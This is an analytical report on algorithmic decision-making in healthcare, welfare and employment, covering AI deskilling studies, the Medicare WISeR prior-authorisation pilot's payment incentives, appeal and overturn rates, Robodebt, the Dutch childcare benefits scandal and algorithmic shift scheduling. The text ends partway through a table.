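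According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had the AI, they assigned patients at random to examinations with or without it, so doctors were not saving it for particular patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the main objections to the study. Patients examined before the centres had the AI differed from those examined afterwards in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. Budzyń and colleagues call their own study "hypothesis-generating".

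van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, take the fall as real but describe it as "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and put the effort into other things, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel. This becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, so they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

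A newer trial found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After it was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

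The Norwegian trial does not rule out a small loss. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A fall as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a fall of 10% or 20% in the odds is still possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

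### Learning with a language model

Most research on language models has tested people learning something new rather than professionals who might lose existing skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several randomised experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary school students with unrestricted AI did better on mathematics practice problems but worse afterwards without it, and that a version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people gave up sooner and did worse on their own after brief AI help with mathematics and reading. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library learned less about it. None of these experiments established a lasting loss of skill.

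How people use AI help seems to matter a good deal. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but how much they had reasoned for themselves predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked. Weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) avoids that difficulty by randomly assigning some people to receive feedback on how they were using the AI. Those people asked the AI for fewer complete answers and did better on a later test without the AI. Access to the AI did not significantly lower test results overall, perhaps because fewer than 40% of the people who had access but received neither feedback nor a reward ever asked for a complete answer.

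These experiments are most relevant to new staff. A caseworker who has always had AI-written assessments may never learn to make one, and would then find it hard to notice a bad one. Nobody has yet followed such recruits long enough to find out whether this happens.

### When an override is likely to help

The bail judges and the child-protection workers were both free to depart from a score, but most of the judges made things worse by doing so, while the workers often made them better. A likely reason is that the workers had more information beyond the score. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and the algorithm had already used much of that report. Allegheny's call workers had heard the allegation and could look up the records that the faulty score had misread. Georgia State's advisers held about ten meetings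 for every student in their group.

The advisers could also learn from their mistakes, because they saw the same students again and could find out whether a new timetable had helped. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, a different judge usually hears the new case, and no judge learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. A judge could therefore hold a mistaken belief about people from out of state for an entire career.

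Knowledge is of little use to staff who cannot act on it. NaviHealth's case managers spoke to families and attended meetings about their patients, but the company's 1% target gave them little freedom to act on what they learned.

No study has varied information, feedback and freedom separately, so this explanation depends on comparing workplaces that also differ in other ways. The explanation is also incomplete, since the best and worst bail judges read the same reports and had the same powers. A ban on overrides would have prevented most of the harm the judges did, but the city would also have lost the judgement of the six or so who did better than the algorithm. The city could not easily have exempted those judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

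## How supplier payment can reward harmful decisions

Some organisations hire a vendor to make decisions as well as supply the software. The vendor then employs the people who could correct a bad output, and its contract determines whether it gains or loses money when they do. One example is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), a pilot whose terms the US government has published. Since January 2026, the pilot has paid technology companies a share of what Medicare is supposed to save when they refuse to approve a treatment.

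### Who decides

WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs, not to private Medicare Advantage plans like Frances Walter's. Traditional Medicare had seldom used prior authorisation, under which an insurer covers a treatment only if the doctor gets approval first. The pilot introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for about a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal.

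The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chooses the treatments and sets the criteria for covering them. One vendor in each state decides whether a patient meets the criteria. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells vendors to use "enhanced technology" alongside clinicians, to answer most requests within three days, and to have a clinician review a request before refusing it on medical grounds. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. They can also treat the patient anyway and appeal after Medicare rejects the bill. If a doctor never asks for approval, the vendor reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

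CMS says that WISeR has not changed what Medicare covers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Both statements can be true, because a company can apply the old criteria more strictly than before.

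### What a refusal earns

An approval earns the vendor nothing. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

*B* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *Q*

*B* is the regional benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends in that area on a visit that includes the treatment. *d* is the WISeR discount, the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's contractors in that state already rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It excludes savings that Medicare would have made without the pilot. The 25% is the vendor's share, which is the same for every treatment. *Q* is a quality multiplier based on measures such as accuracy and speed. It is 100% for vendors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60–84%, and 90% for those below 60%.

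For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 20%, a vendor with a good quality score receives $200 per refusal (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.25), and a vendor with the worst possible score receives $180.

The vendor loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, or if an appeal leads Medicare to pay. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before it settles accounts, and if an appeal later overturns a refusal, CMS takes back any money it has already paid for that refusal. CMS may also advance half of the expected total, without any quality adjustment, and correct the amount later.

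### Fourteen wrongful refusals

For example, a vendor with a full quality score that makes 100 sound refusals, none of them reversed, earns 100 × $200 = $20,000. Suppose it also makes 14 wrongful refusals, and its quality score falls to the lowest band, which pays $180 per refusal. If doctors and patients overturn a fifth of the wrongful refusals, 11.2 of them stand on average, and the vendor earns 111.2 × $180 = $20,016. With 13 wrongful refusals it would have earned $19,872. The cut in pay therefore outweighs the extra income only if the vendor adds 13 or fewer wrongful refusals.

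The break-even point does not depend on the price of the treatment, but it does depend on how many wrongful refusals people overturn.

| Share of wrongful refusals overturned | Number needed to outweigh a 5% cut | Number needed to outweigh a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 | 14 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |
| 80% | 27 | 56 |
| 95% | 106 | 223 |

If the wrongful refusals don't push the vendor into a lower band, it gains money from even the first one. Once the vendor is in the lowest band, its multiplier cannot fall further, so each additional wrongful refusal earns it another 0.8 × $180 = $144 on average.

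Better software would not remove the incentive to refuse requests that probably qualify. Suppose a well-calibrated tool estimates a 90% chance that a request meets Medicare's criteria. The vendor earns nothing by approving it. If the vendor refuses it, the refusal has a 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% chance of being overturned, so a vendor with a full quality score can expect to earn 0.82 × $200 = $164.

This arithmetic leaves out several costs. The vendor has to pay for reviewing every resubmission. If each review costs $72 and doctors resubmit a wrongly refused request twice on average, those reviews use up the $144. CMS can also audit vendors, demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or end the contract. A company whose contract could run until the end of 2031 would be foolish to risk it for an extra $16. But fifty wrongful refusals would raise its income to $25,200, 26% more than it earned from the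 sound refusals. The quality adjustment is too small to deter that by itself, so deterrence also depends heavily on how persistent doctors are and how closely CMS checks. There is no evidence that any vendor has made wrongful refusals on purpose.

### CMS's case for the design

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these terms reward a vendor for getting the first decision right. The vendor is paid only once per patient for a given treatment, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. Refusing a sound request therefore creates more work, possibly including a phone call between two doctors, for a payment the vendor may never keep. The software also cannot refuse a request by itself, because an appropriately licensed clinician must review every refusal.

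Early figures from Texas suggest that this review can change decisions. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the vendor there approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that had initially failed, so they were evidently not just endorsing the first result. It is a little worrying, though, that they overturned more than half of those results.

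CMS also has a good reason to want a vendor that looks hard for waste. The average price of a skin substitute treatment rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and government inspectors reported odd billing patterns and several cases of fraud, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Medicare reimburses its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, so their payment gives them no reason to refuse a sound claim but also little reason to pursue a doubtful one.

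The safeguards have gaps, however. When someone overturns a refusal, the vendor earns what it would have earned by approving the request, less the cost of the extra reviews, and owes the patient nothing for the wait. The guide also allows refusals for technical errors or insufficient information, and the vendor can apparently earn the full amount for such a refusal if the doctor never corrects the paperwork. After 120 days, a repeated request counts as a new one. As the guide is worded, a vendor that approves a treatment on day 130 could keep its payment for the original refusal, and one that refuses again could earn a second payment.

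From July 2026, a further safeguard exempts doctors from requesting approval if they have made at least ten requests in an assessment period and had 90% of them approved. But the vendor works out who qualifies, and it cannot earn anything from exempt doctors. A doctor who makes ten requests stays in the scheme if two are wrongly refused.

### The first months

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of them. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. A respondent to a feedback survey about Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, described watching three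 patients cry at the bedside while they waited to hear about a procedure for spinal fractures.

The 20,000 figure includes all refusals, whether or not they were justified. Some of those patients probably did not meet Medicare's criteria, and some of their doctors may have left out a document. An independent clinician would have to review a sample of the files to find out how many refusals were wrong. Hanson reports that CMS had doubts about Virtix and wrote to the company in March about "denial patterns that raise questions".

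The most detailed figures on delays come from a Washington State Hospital Association survey of 16 hospitals, which Sen. Maria Cantwell's office published in April in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight. At the University of Washington's hospitals, the vendor took 15 to 20 days on average to answer a request, and almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections. Neither source is neutral, because Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose income when procedures do not go ahead, but the delays match CMS's own records.

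In February, Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, asked for an injection for severe back pain. WISeR's reviewers refused it on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. While he waited, he could not drive or leave the house. Under the payment formula, Virtix should have earned nothing from the refusal, but the formula also does not penalise it for the delay.

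The first study of the pilot's effects compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, use of steroid injections was 15% lower than trends elsewhere predicted, and use of the other targeted treatments was about 20% lower (University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*). Use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, so the pilot probably caused the fall. The researchers could not tell whether patients had missed useful or wasteful care. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, is fairly positive about the result, because refusing an elective procedure with no clear evidence behind it can spare patients its side effects as well as save money.

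The total effect on Medicare is probably modest. KFF counted about 207,500 people in the six states who had used the targeted treatments in 2024. Nationwide, these treatments made up 5.3% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services, and skin substitutes accounted for 83% of that. A separate national price change should cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026, far more than six vendors could save by refusing them. The regional benchmark uses current prices, so the price change also removes most of what a vendor could earn from refusing a skin substitute. Most of the patients the pilot affects want treatment for pain.

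### Incentives or a rushed launch?

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Much of that seems to have come from how quickly it launched, six months after CMS announced the pilot. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. It said that it had joined about a month later than the others and that its problems were technical. Innovaccer missed two deadlines for opening its online portal.

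The payment formula does not explain these backlogs, since a vendor earns nothing from a request it has not decided. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which meant giving up all its income from refusals. CMS also used its powers, demanding a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatening to withhold the company's pay. EFF reports that Virtix also had to submit a plan.

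The formula may still have prolonged the delays. Hiring more reviewers to clear a queue of sound requests costs a vendor money and earns it nothing, and leaving the queue alone risks at most a tenth of its pay under the quality adjustment.

The cause of the refusals is harder to establish. All six vendors work under the same formula, yet one refused most requests and another planned to approve everything, so the formula cannot be the only influence. Doctors also had to learn what to send. Steroid injections were down about 21% in the first quarter but only 9% in the second, which could mean that vendors had fixed their systems or that doctors had got better at the paperwork. The other treatments were down 21% and then 18%. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, suggests in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of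 services* (2026) that the extra work may end up changing relatively little about who gets care. To isolate the effect of the payment terms, CMS would have to pay some vendors a flat fee per review and compare their decisions with those of the other vendors on similar requests.

### Still running in December 2026

In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal the WISeR pilot (Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding, but it stalled. A stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December has kept the pilot running. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and their House healthcare task force has recommended ending the pilot.

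CMS has postponed two of the treatments it planned to include, but says it may add other treatments, regions and companies. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possibilities. Delays like those in Washington would do much more harm to patients waiting for these services than to patients waiting for a knee operation.

### What the buyer can see

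An organisation that buys decisions from a vendor can easily measure savings and speed. A wrongful refusal is much harder to detect, because it appears in the accounts as a saving unless someone challenges it, and many people never do.

Even the figures on decision speed can mislead. CMS told members of Congress that vendors were deciding within about one to three days. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), 31 House members replied that this seemed to cover only the time until the vendor's decision. A doctor then has to wait for a tracking number before sending in the claim, and one respondent to the Ohio survey had waited more than six weeks for theirs. The House members also asked CMS for each state's refusal, appeal and reversal rates, and asked when it would publish its first audit.

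A buyer may also be unable to examine how the vendor's system works, in which case it can only check finished decisions one at a time. EFF says little is known about the algorithms used in WISeR or the data behind them, and has asked CMS for any tests of their accuracy and bias. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, 2026) calls for more transparency about how such tools approve or deny claims at private insurers. Access to the system would let a buyer submit invented requests with known answers, or see how doubtful a case must be before the software passes it to a clinician for refusal.

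Checking a random sample of refusals can still deter wrongful ones if the penalty is large enough. In the example above, a vendor with a full quality score earns $160 on average from a wrongful refusal. If the buyer audits one refusal in twenty, each wrongful refusal it finds must cost the vendor 20 × $160 = $3,200 to cancel the gain. Under WISeR's formula, a vendor that loses an appeal gives back $200.

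## Why errors persist when affected people cannot contest them

If nobody audits its refusals, an organisation usually learns of a wrongful one only when the affected person appeals. Most people never appeal, so most refusals go unchecked.

### What an appeal takes

A private Medicare insurer may refuse to pay for a hospital patient to move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy for a few weeks after an illness or operation. To reverse the refusal, the patient has to know about it, understand the reason enough to answer it, find time to gather records, have money to get by in the meantime, and be well enough to wait. If each of these five requirements stopped three in ten of the patients who reached it, only 17% (0.7⁵) would meet them all.

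*OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) quotes Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, as saying that an appeal is "taxing on a good day". People whose memory or reasoning is failing are especially unlikely to manage one, and the relatives who step in may know nothing about the care at issue.

The delay after a refusal also harms patients. Refusals delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and many patients pay a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait. Healthcare Dive reports that a longer hospital stay raises the risk of infection, and that patients who start rehabilitation late may need more care afterwards.

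Patients who win an appeal against a notice ending their care may then receive another one. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many patients this had happened to.

An insurer loses little when nobody appeals a wrongful refusal. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. If an insurer wrongly refuses 100 stays at that price and 18 patients appeal and win, it avoids paying about $1.3 million for the other 82. Each appeal would have to cost the insurer about $73,000 to cancel that saving. The real saving is smaller, because the insurer still has to pay for care at home and for patients who return to hospital, but an appeal is unlikely to cost close to $73,000.

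### What the Inspector General counted

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests (about 13,500 of 109,400). Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals (2,445), and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals (2,313). The counts appear in Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026).

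UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and reversed its decision in all but about three of them (99.7%). Healthcare Dive attributes the high overall reversal rate largely to UnitedHealth, but based on the counts, the other 18 insurers together still reversed their decisions in about 91% of appeals.

NaviHealth, the contractor in Frances Walter's case, handled half of all the requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

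Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from other patients. Residents already have some nursing care, which may account for part of the difference. But Blumenthal and Hawley note in their letter that NaviHealth refused residents at a rate nearly 50% higher than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. NaviHealth had barred coordinators from approving rehabilitation for most residents, but that rule ended seven months before June 2024, so it cannot explain the gap.

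The study counts refusals and appeals regardless of which software or staff produced them, so it does not isolate the effect of any algorithm. It also leaves out decisions to stop paying partway through a stay, which are what nH Predict, the program at issue in the Lokken lawsuit, is best known for. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* points out that the figures cover only the first request for admission. Facilities then have to submit two to four more requests, on average, to continue a patient's care. Walter's insurer paid for her first 16 days and then stopped, so the study would not count a case like hers as a refusal.

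### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 95% overturn rate is the share of appealed refusals that insurers reversed, not the share of all refusals that were wrong. Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 180 and insurers reversed 171 of those, but nobody tested whether the other 820 were correct.

If every reversal corrected a real error, the published figures are consistent with anywhere from 17% to 99% of the 1,000 refusals being wrongful. The total is 171 if all 820 untested refusals were sound, and 991 if all of them were wrongful.

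For example, two hypothetical insurers each refuse 1,000 requests. Both reverse every wrongful refusal that a patient appeals, and no other refusals.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 900 |
| Wrongful refusals appealed | 171 (86%) | 171 (19%) |
| Sound refusals | 800 | 100 |
| Sound refusals appealed | 9 (1%) | 9 (9%) |
| Share of all refusals appealed | 18% | 18% |
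| Overturn rate | 95% | 95% |

Insurer B makes more than four times as many wrongful refusals, but a regulator who saw only the last two rows could not tell the companies apart. Insurer A's figures would arise only if its patients were remarkably good at recognising a wrongful refusal and nearly all of those wrongly refused had the strength to appeal. That seems unlikely given the obstacles, so the true share is probably well above 17% if the reversals corrected real errors. It could also be well below 95%, since doctors have more reason to appeal when the case is strong.

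To find the error rate, someone has to examine refusals that nobody appealed. HHS OIG did this in an earlier study, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Coding experts and physicians reviewed a random sample of refusals, for all kinds of care, that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. Yet insurers had reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The two figures cover different years and mixes of cases, and the 75% includes refused bills as well as refused treatments, but an overturn rate can evidently be several times the error rate.

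According to the same study, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests for prior authorisation in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, just under 6%. As a rough estimate, if 13% of refusals were wrongful that year too, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful ones.

Some errors in the sample were easy to spot. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient had already received a cane. Medicare has no such limit. Another insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier treatment that it already had on file.

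Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, across all services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). People appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 81% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 3.6 million refusals went unappealed. A developer who later trained a model on the final decisions would teach it that all 3.6 million were correct.

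### The insurers' replies

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objects that HHS OIG gave no reasons for the refusals. According to Connole, AHIP argues that some were administrative, for example because a facility was outside the insurer's network, and that insurers often reverse a refusal once a doctor's office sends a missing document. When a document was missing, the insurer may have been right to refuse given the information it had, in which case even the 17% minimum is too high. If half the reversals happened this way, the minimum would be about 9%.

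This is a fair objection to calling every reversal an error by the insurer, but it matters less to a patient who was entitled to the care all along and spent another five days in hospital because of a missing form. It also does not easily explain the differences between insurers. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the second of the June 2026 studies, found that insurers reversed between 14% and 86% of appealed refusals of inpatient rehabilitation, depending on the company. For missing paperwork to explain that range, hospitals would have to be far more careless with some insurers' forms than with others'.

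KFF suggests another reason why a reversal may not be an admission of error. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer counts against its public quality rating. When few people appeal, an insurer may find it cheaper to approve every appeal than to risk a lower rating. This would explain a reversal rate as high as 99.7% even if the refusals were correct. The insurer would then be paying for care because someone appealed, whether or not the patient needed it.

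AHIP also argues that care after a hospital stay needs close scrutiny because much of it is wasteful. *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026) cites an earlier HHS OIG estimate that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. The estimate is a good reason to check requests, but it does not show that insurers refused the right ones. UnitedHealth did not comment on the new studies.

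The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, says the figures are out of date because insurers have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations across all their markets. Fewer requests should mean fewer refusals, but the same share of refusals could still be wrongful. HHS OIG acknowledges that its data cannot show whether any refusal was inappropriate. It plans to review a sample of case files, which could show how many were.

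### Robodebt and the duty to disprove a debt

A patient who is refused coverage has to persuade the insurer to start paying. Some governments have gone further and demanded money back from people unless they could prove an official calculation wrong. The next three cases are included because the systems stayed in use despite years of complaints. These systems were faulty or unlawful, so they are not examples of accurate AI causing harm, and machine learning was not the main part of the Australian or Dutch system.

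Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total by 26.

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income while she is on benefits. Her tax record accurately shows an annual income of A$26,000 (13 × A$2,000), which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. By this calculation, she hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, so the government demands benefits back. To clear her name, she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

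Some people did challenge their debts and win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions, where a loss could have helped everyone else whose debt was based on an average. By accepting the individual losses, the department could keep pursuing the other debts. It kept using averages until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

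A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism" and found that its designers had disregarded social security law. It also found that officials had misled the cabinet by not disclosing that the scheme would average people's income. The commission criticised the government for ignoring how many people on benefits had neither the means nor the ability to dispute a debt online.

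### Dutch parents who appealed and lost

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. It demanded that they repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. About 8,000 other parents could have to repay the full amount over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. The authority also used a risk model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check, but strict laws and human fraud investigators caused most of the harm.

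Investigators often assumed, with no figures to support it, that 80% of the parents who used a suspect childcare agency were fraudsters. In 2014 the authority classed 317 clients of one agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, nearly all of whom had dual nationality. A judge had found no fraud at the agency in 2012, and visits to 16 of its childminders in 2013 had found none either. Even if the 80% had been right, treating all 317 as guilty would have punished about 63 innocent families.

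These parents could appeal, but it did them little good because the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held until October 2019 that the law required full repayment, however small the mistake. An official who judged the system by its overturn rate would have seen few reversals and might have concluded that the decisions were sound. The insurers' overturn rate is very high and the Dutch rate must have been very low, but neither measures how many decisions were wrongful, because each depends on who appeals and what rule the reviewer applies.

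Warnings from inside and outside the authority also failed to change the policy. A former employee who handled objections between 2014 and 2016 said he had repeatedly told his supervisor that parents were being treated unfairly. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 parents, and one of the authority's lawyers reported that it was acting unlawfully. Journalists brought the affair to wide public attention in 2018, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

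### Arkansas and the missing explanation

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. That year the state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. When people asked why their hours had changed, nurses could tell them only that the computer had decided.

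A person can show that an assessor recorded the wrong answer, but cannot show that the software mishandled a diagnosis if nobody will explain how the software uses it. The faults in how the software handled diabetes and cerebral palsy became known only after legal aid lawyers sued and the state had to explain its calculations.

In 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of it. The ruling helped everyone in the programme, which an appeal about one person's hours could not have done. But if the state had given proper notice, that challenge might have failed and left the same errors in place.

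### Who gains power and who loses it

A test for fairness between groups could miss much of this. The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe explain why in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They argue that most definitions of fairness require a system to treat people of equal "merit" alike. Merit here means whatever the decision-maker is trying to find, such as a job applicant's productivity or a defendant's low risk of reoffending.

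Kasy and Abebe make three objections to such definitions of fairness. The definitions accept any inequality that follows from merit, without asking whether the decision-maker chose the right goal. They consider only how people are treated within one system and ignore the rest of their lives. They also compare groups, so they overlook inequality within each group. An employer that predicted productivity perfectly and paid everyone accordingly would pass such a fairness test, even if the new pay scale left many workers much poorer.

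"Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making" proposes judging a system in two other ways, by measuring how it changes overall inequality in people's welfare and by asking who has the power to choose its goal and whose interests that goal serves. To make the second idea more precise, the paper works backwards from a system's decisions to the weight it would have to place on each person's welfare for those decisions to be the best ones. For example, if an insurer refuses a $16,000 stay that is worth $40,000 to the patient, the refusal makes sense only if the insurer values a dollar of benefit to the patient at less than 16,000 ÷ 40,000 = 40 cents of its own money.

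Comparing an insurer's first decisions across groups can miss harm caused by unequal access to appeals. Imagine that groups A and B have equal numbers of people entitled to care, and the insurer wrongly refuses 100 people in each. Its first decisions pass a fairness test that compares the rates of wrongful refusal. In group A, 60 of those refused have a relative or lawyer who can help them appeal, and all 60 win. In group B, only 10 have that help, and they also win. After the appeals, 40 people in group A and 90 in group B are still without care they were entitled to.

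A regulator could detect that gap by comparing the groups after appeals instead of before. Now suppose that 10 people in each group appeal and win. The groups are equal before and after appeals, but 180 of the 200 people go without care, the insurer keeps the money, and the few who get their care are those with help. A regulator who only compared the groups would find nothing wrong, but one who used Kasy and Abebe's approach would ask why the insurer can leave 180 people without care because of its mistakes.

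This approach is harder to apply than a fairness metric. An analyst can count refusals by race or sex from existing records, but has to estimate what a nursing stay is worth to each patient, and people will disagree about the estimate. Unequal power also does not prove that a decision is wrong. An insurer that refuses useless treatment may be protecting other members from higher premiums, even though the patient has no realistic way to fight the refusal.

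## When employees are the people being scored and scheduled

An employee who contests a score is challenging the organisation that chose the system, holds the data behind it and can dismiss them, whereas a patient who appeals an insurer's refusal seldom risks losing their insurance by doing so.

According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the OECD uses "algorithmic management" to mean software that does some or all of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring and evaluating tasks. A frontline worker can also be the person affected. NaviHealth's case managers, for example, used a program to help make decisions about patients, and the company judged the case managers against the program's projections.

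Even a small risk of dismissal can stop employees from reporting scoring errors. Suppose an error costs an employee a $500 bonus, and a complaint has a 60% chance of recovering it. Complaining therefore gains them $300 on average (0.6 × $500). If they see a 2% chance of being fired for complaining, and losing the job would cost them $20,000, the expected loss is $400 (0.02 × $20,000). That is more than the expected gain, so they keep quiet.

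### Shifts that follow the forecast

Starbucks used software to fit baristas' shifts to predicted demand, and some baristas ended up "clopening", which means closing the shop late at night and opening it early the next morning. Starbucks promised to phase out the practice after The New York Times reported on it, but later reporting found that it had not done so (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024, *No Simple Fix*, citing Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*).

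An accurate forecast of coffee sales can still lead to a rota that leaves baristas too little time to sleep between shifts, because sales don't depend on how much they sleep. An employer can require a minimum gap between shifts without changing the forecast.

Scheduling software that matches staffing closely to demand can also pass the cost of uncertainty to employees. Suppose a café needs three baristas on half of all Saturdays and five on the other half, and a shift pays $75. The café can guarantee shifts to all five, or guarantee three and keep two on call. Each of the two on call pays $30 for childcare every Saturday, whether or not the café calls them in.

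| How the café treats the two extra baristas | Café's average wage bill | What each keeps on average after childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees their shifts | $375 | $45 |
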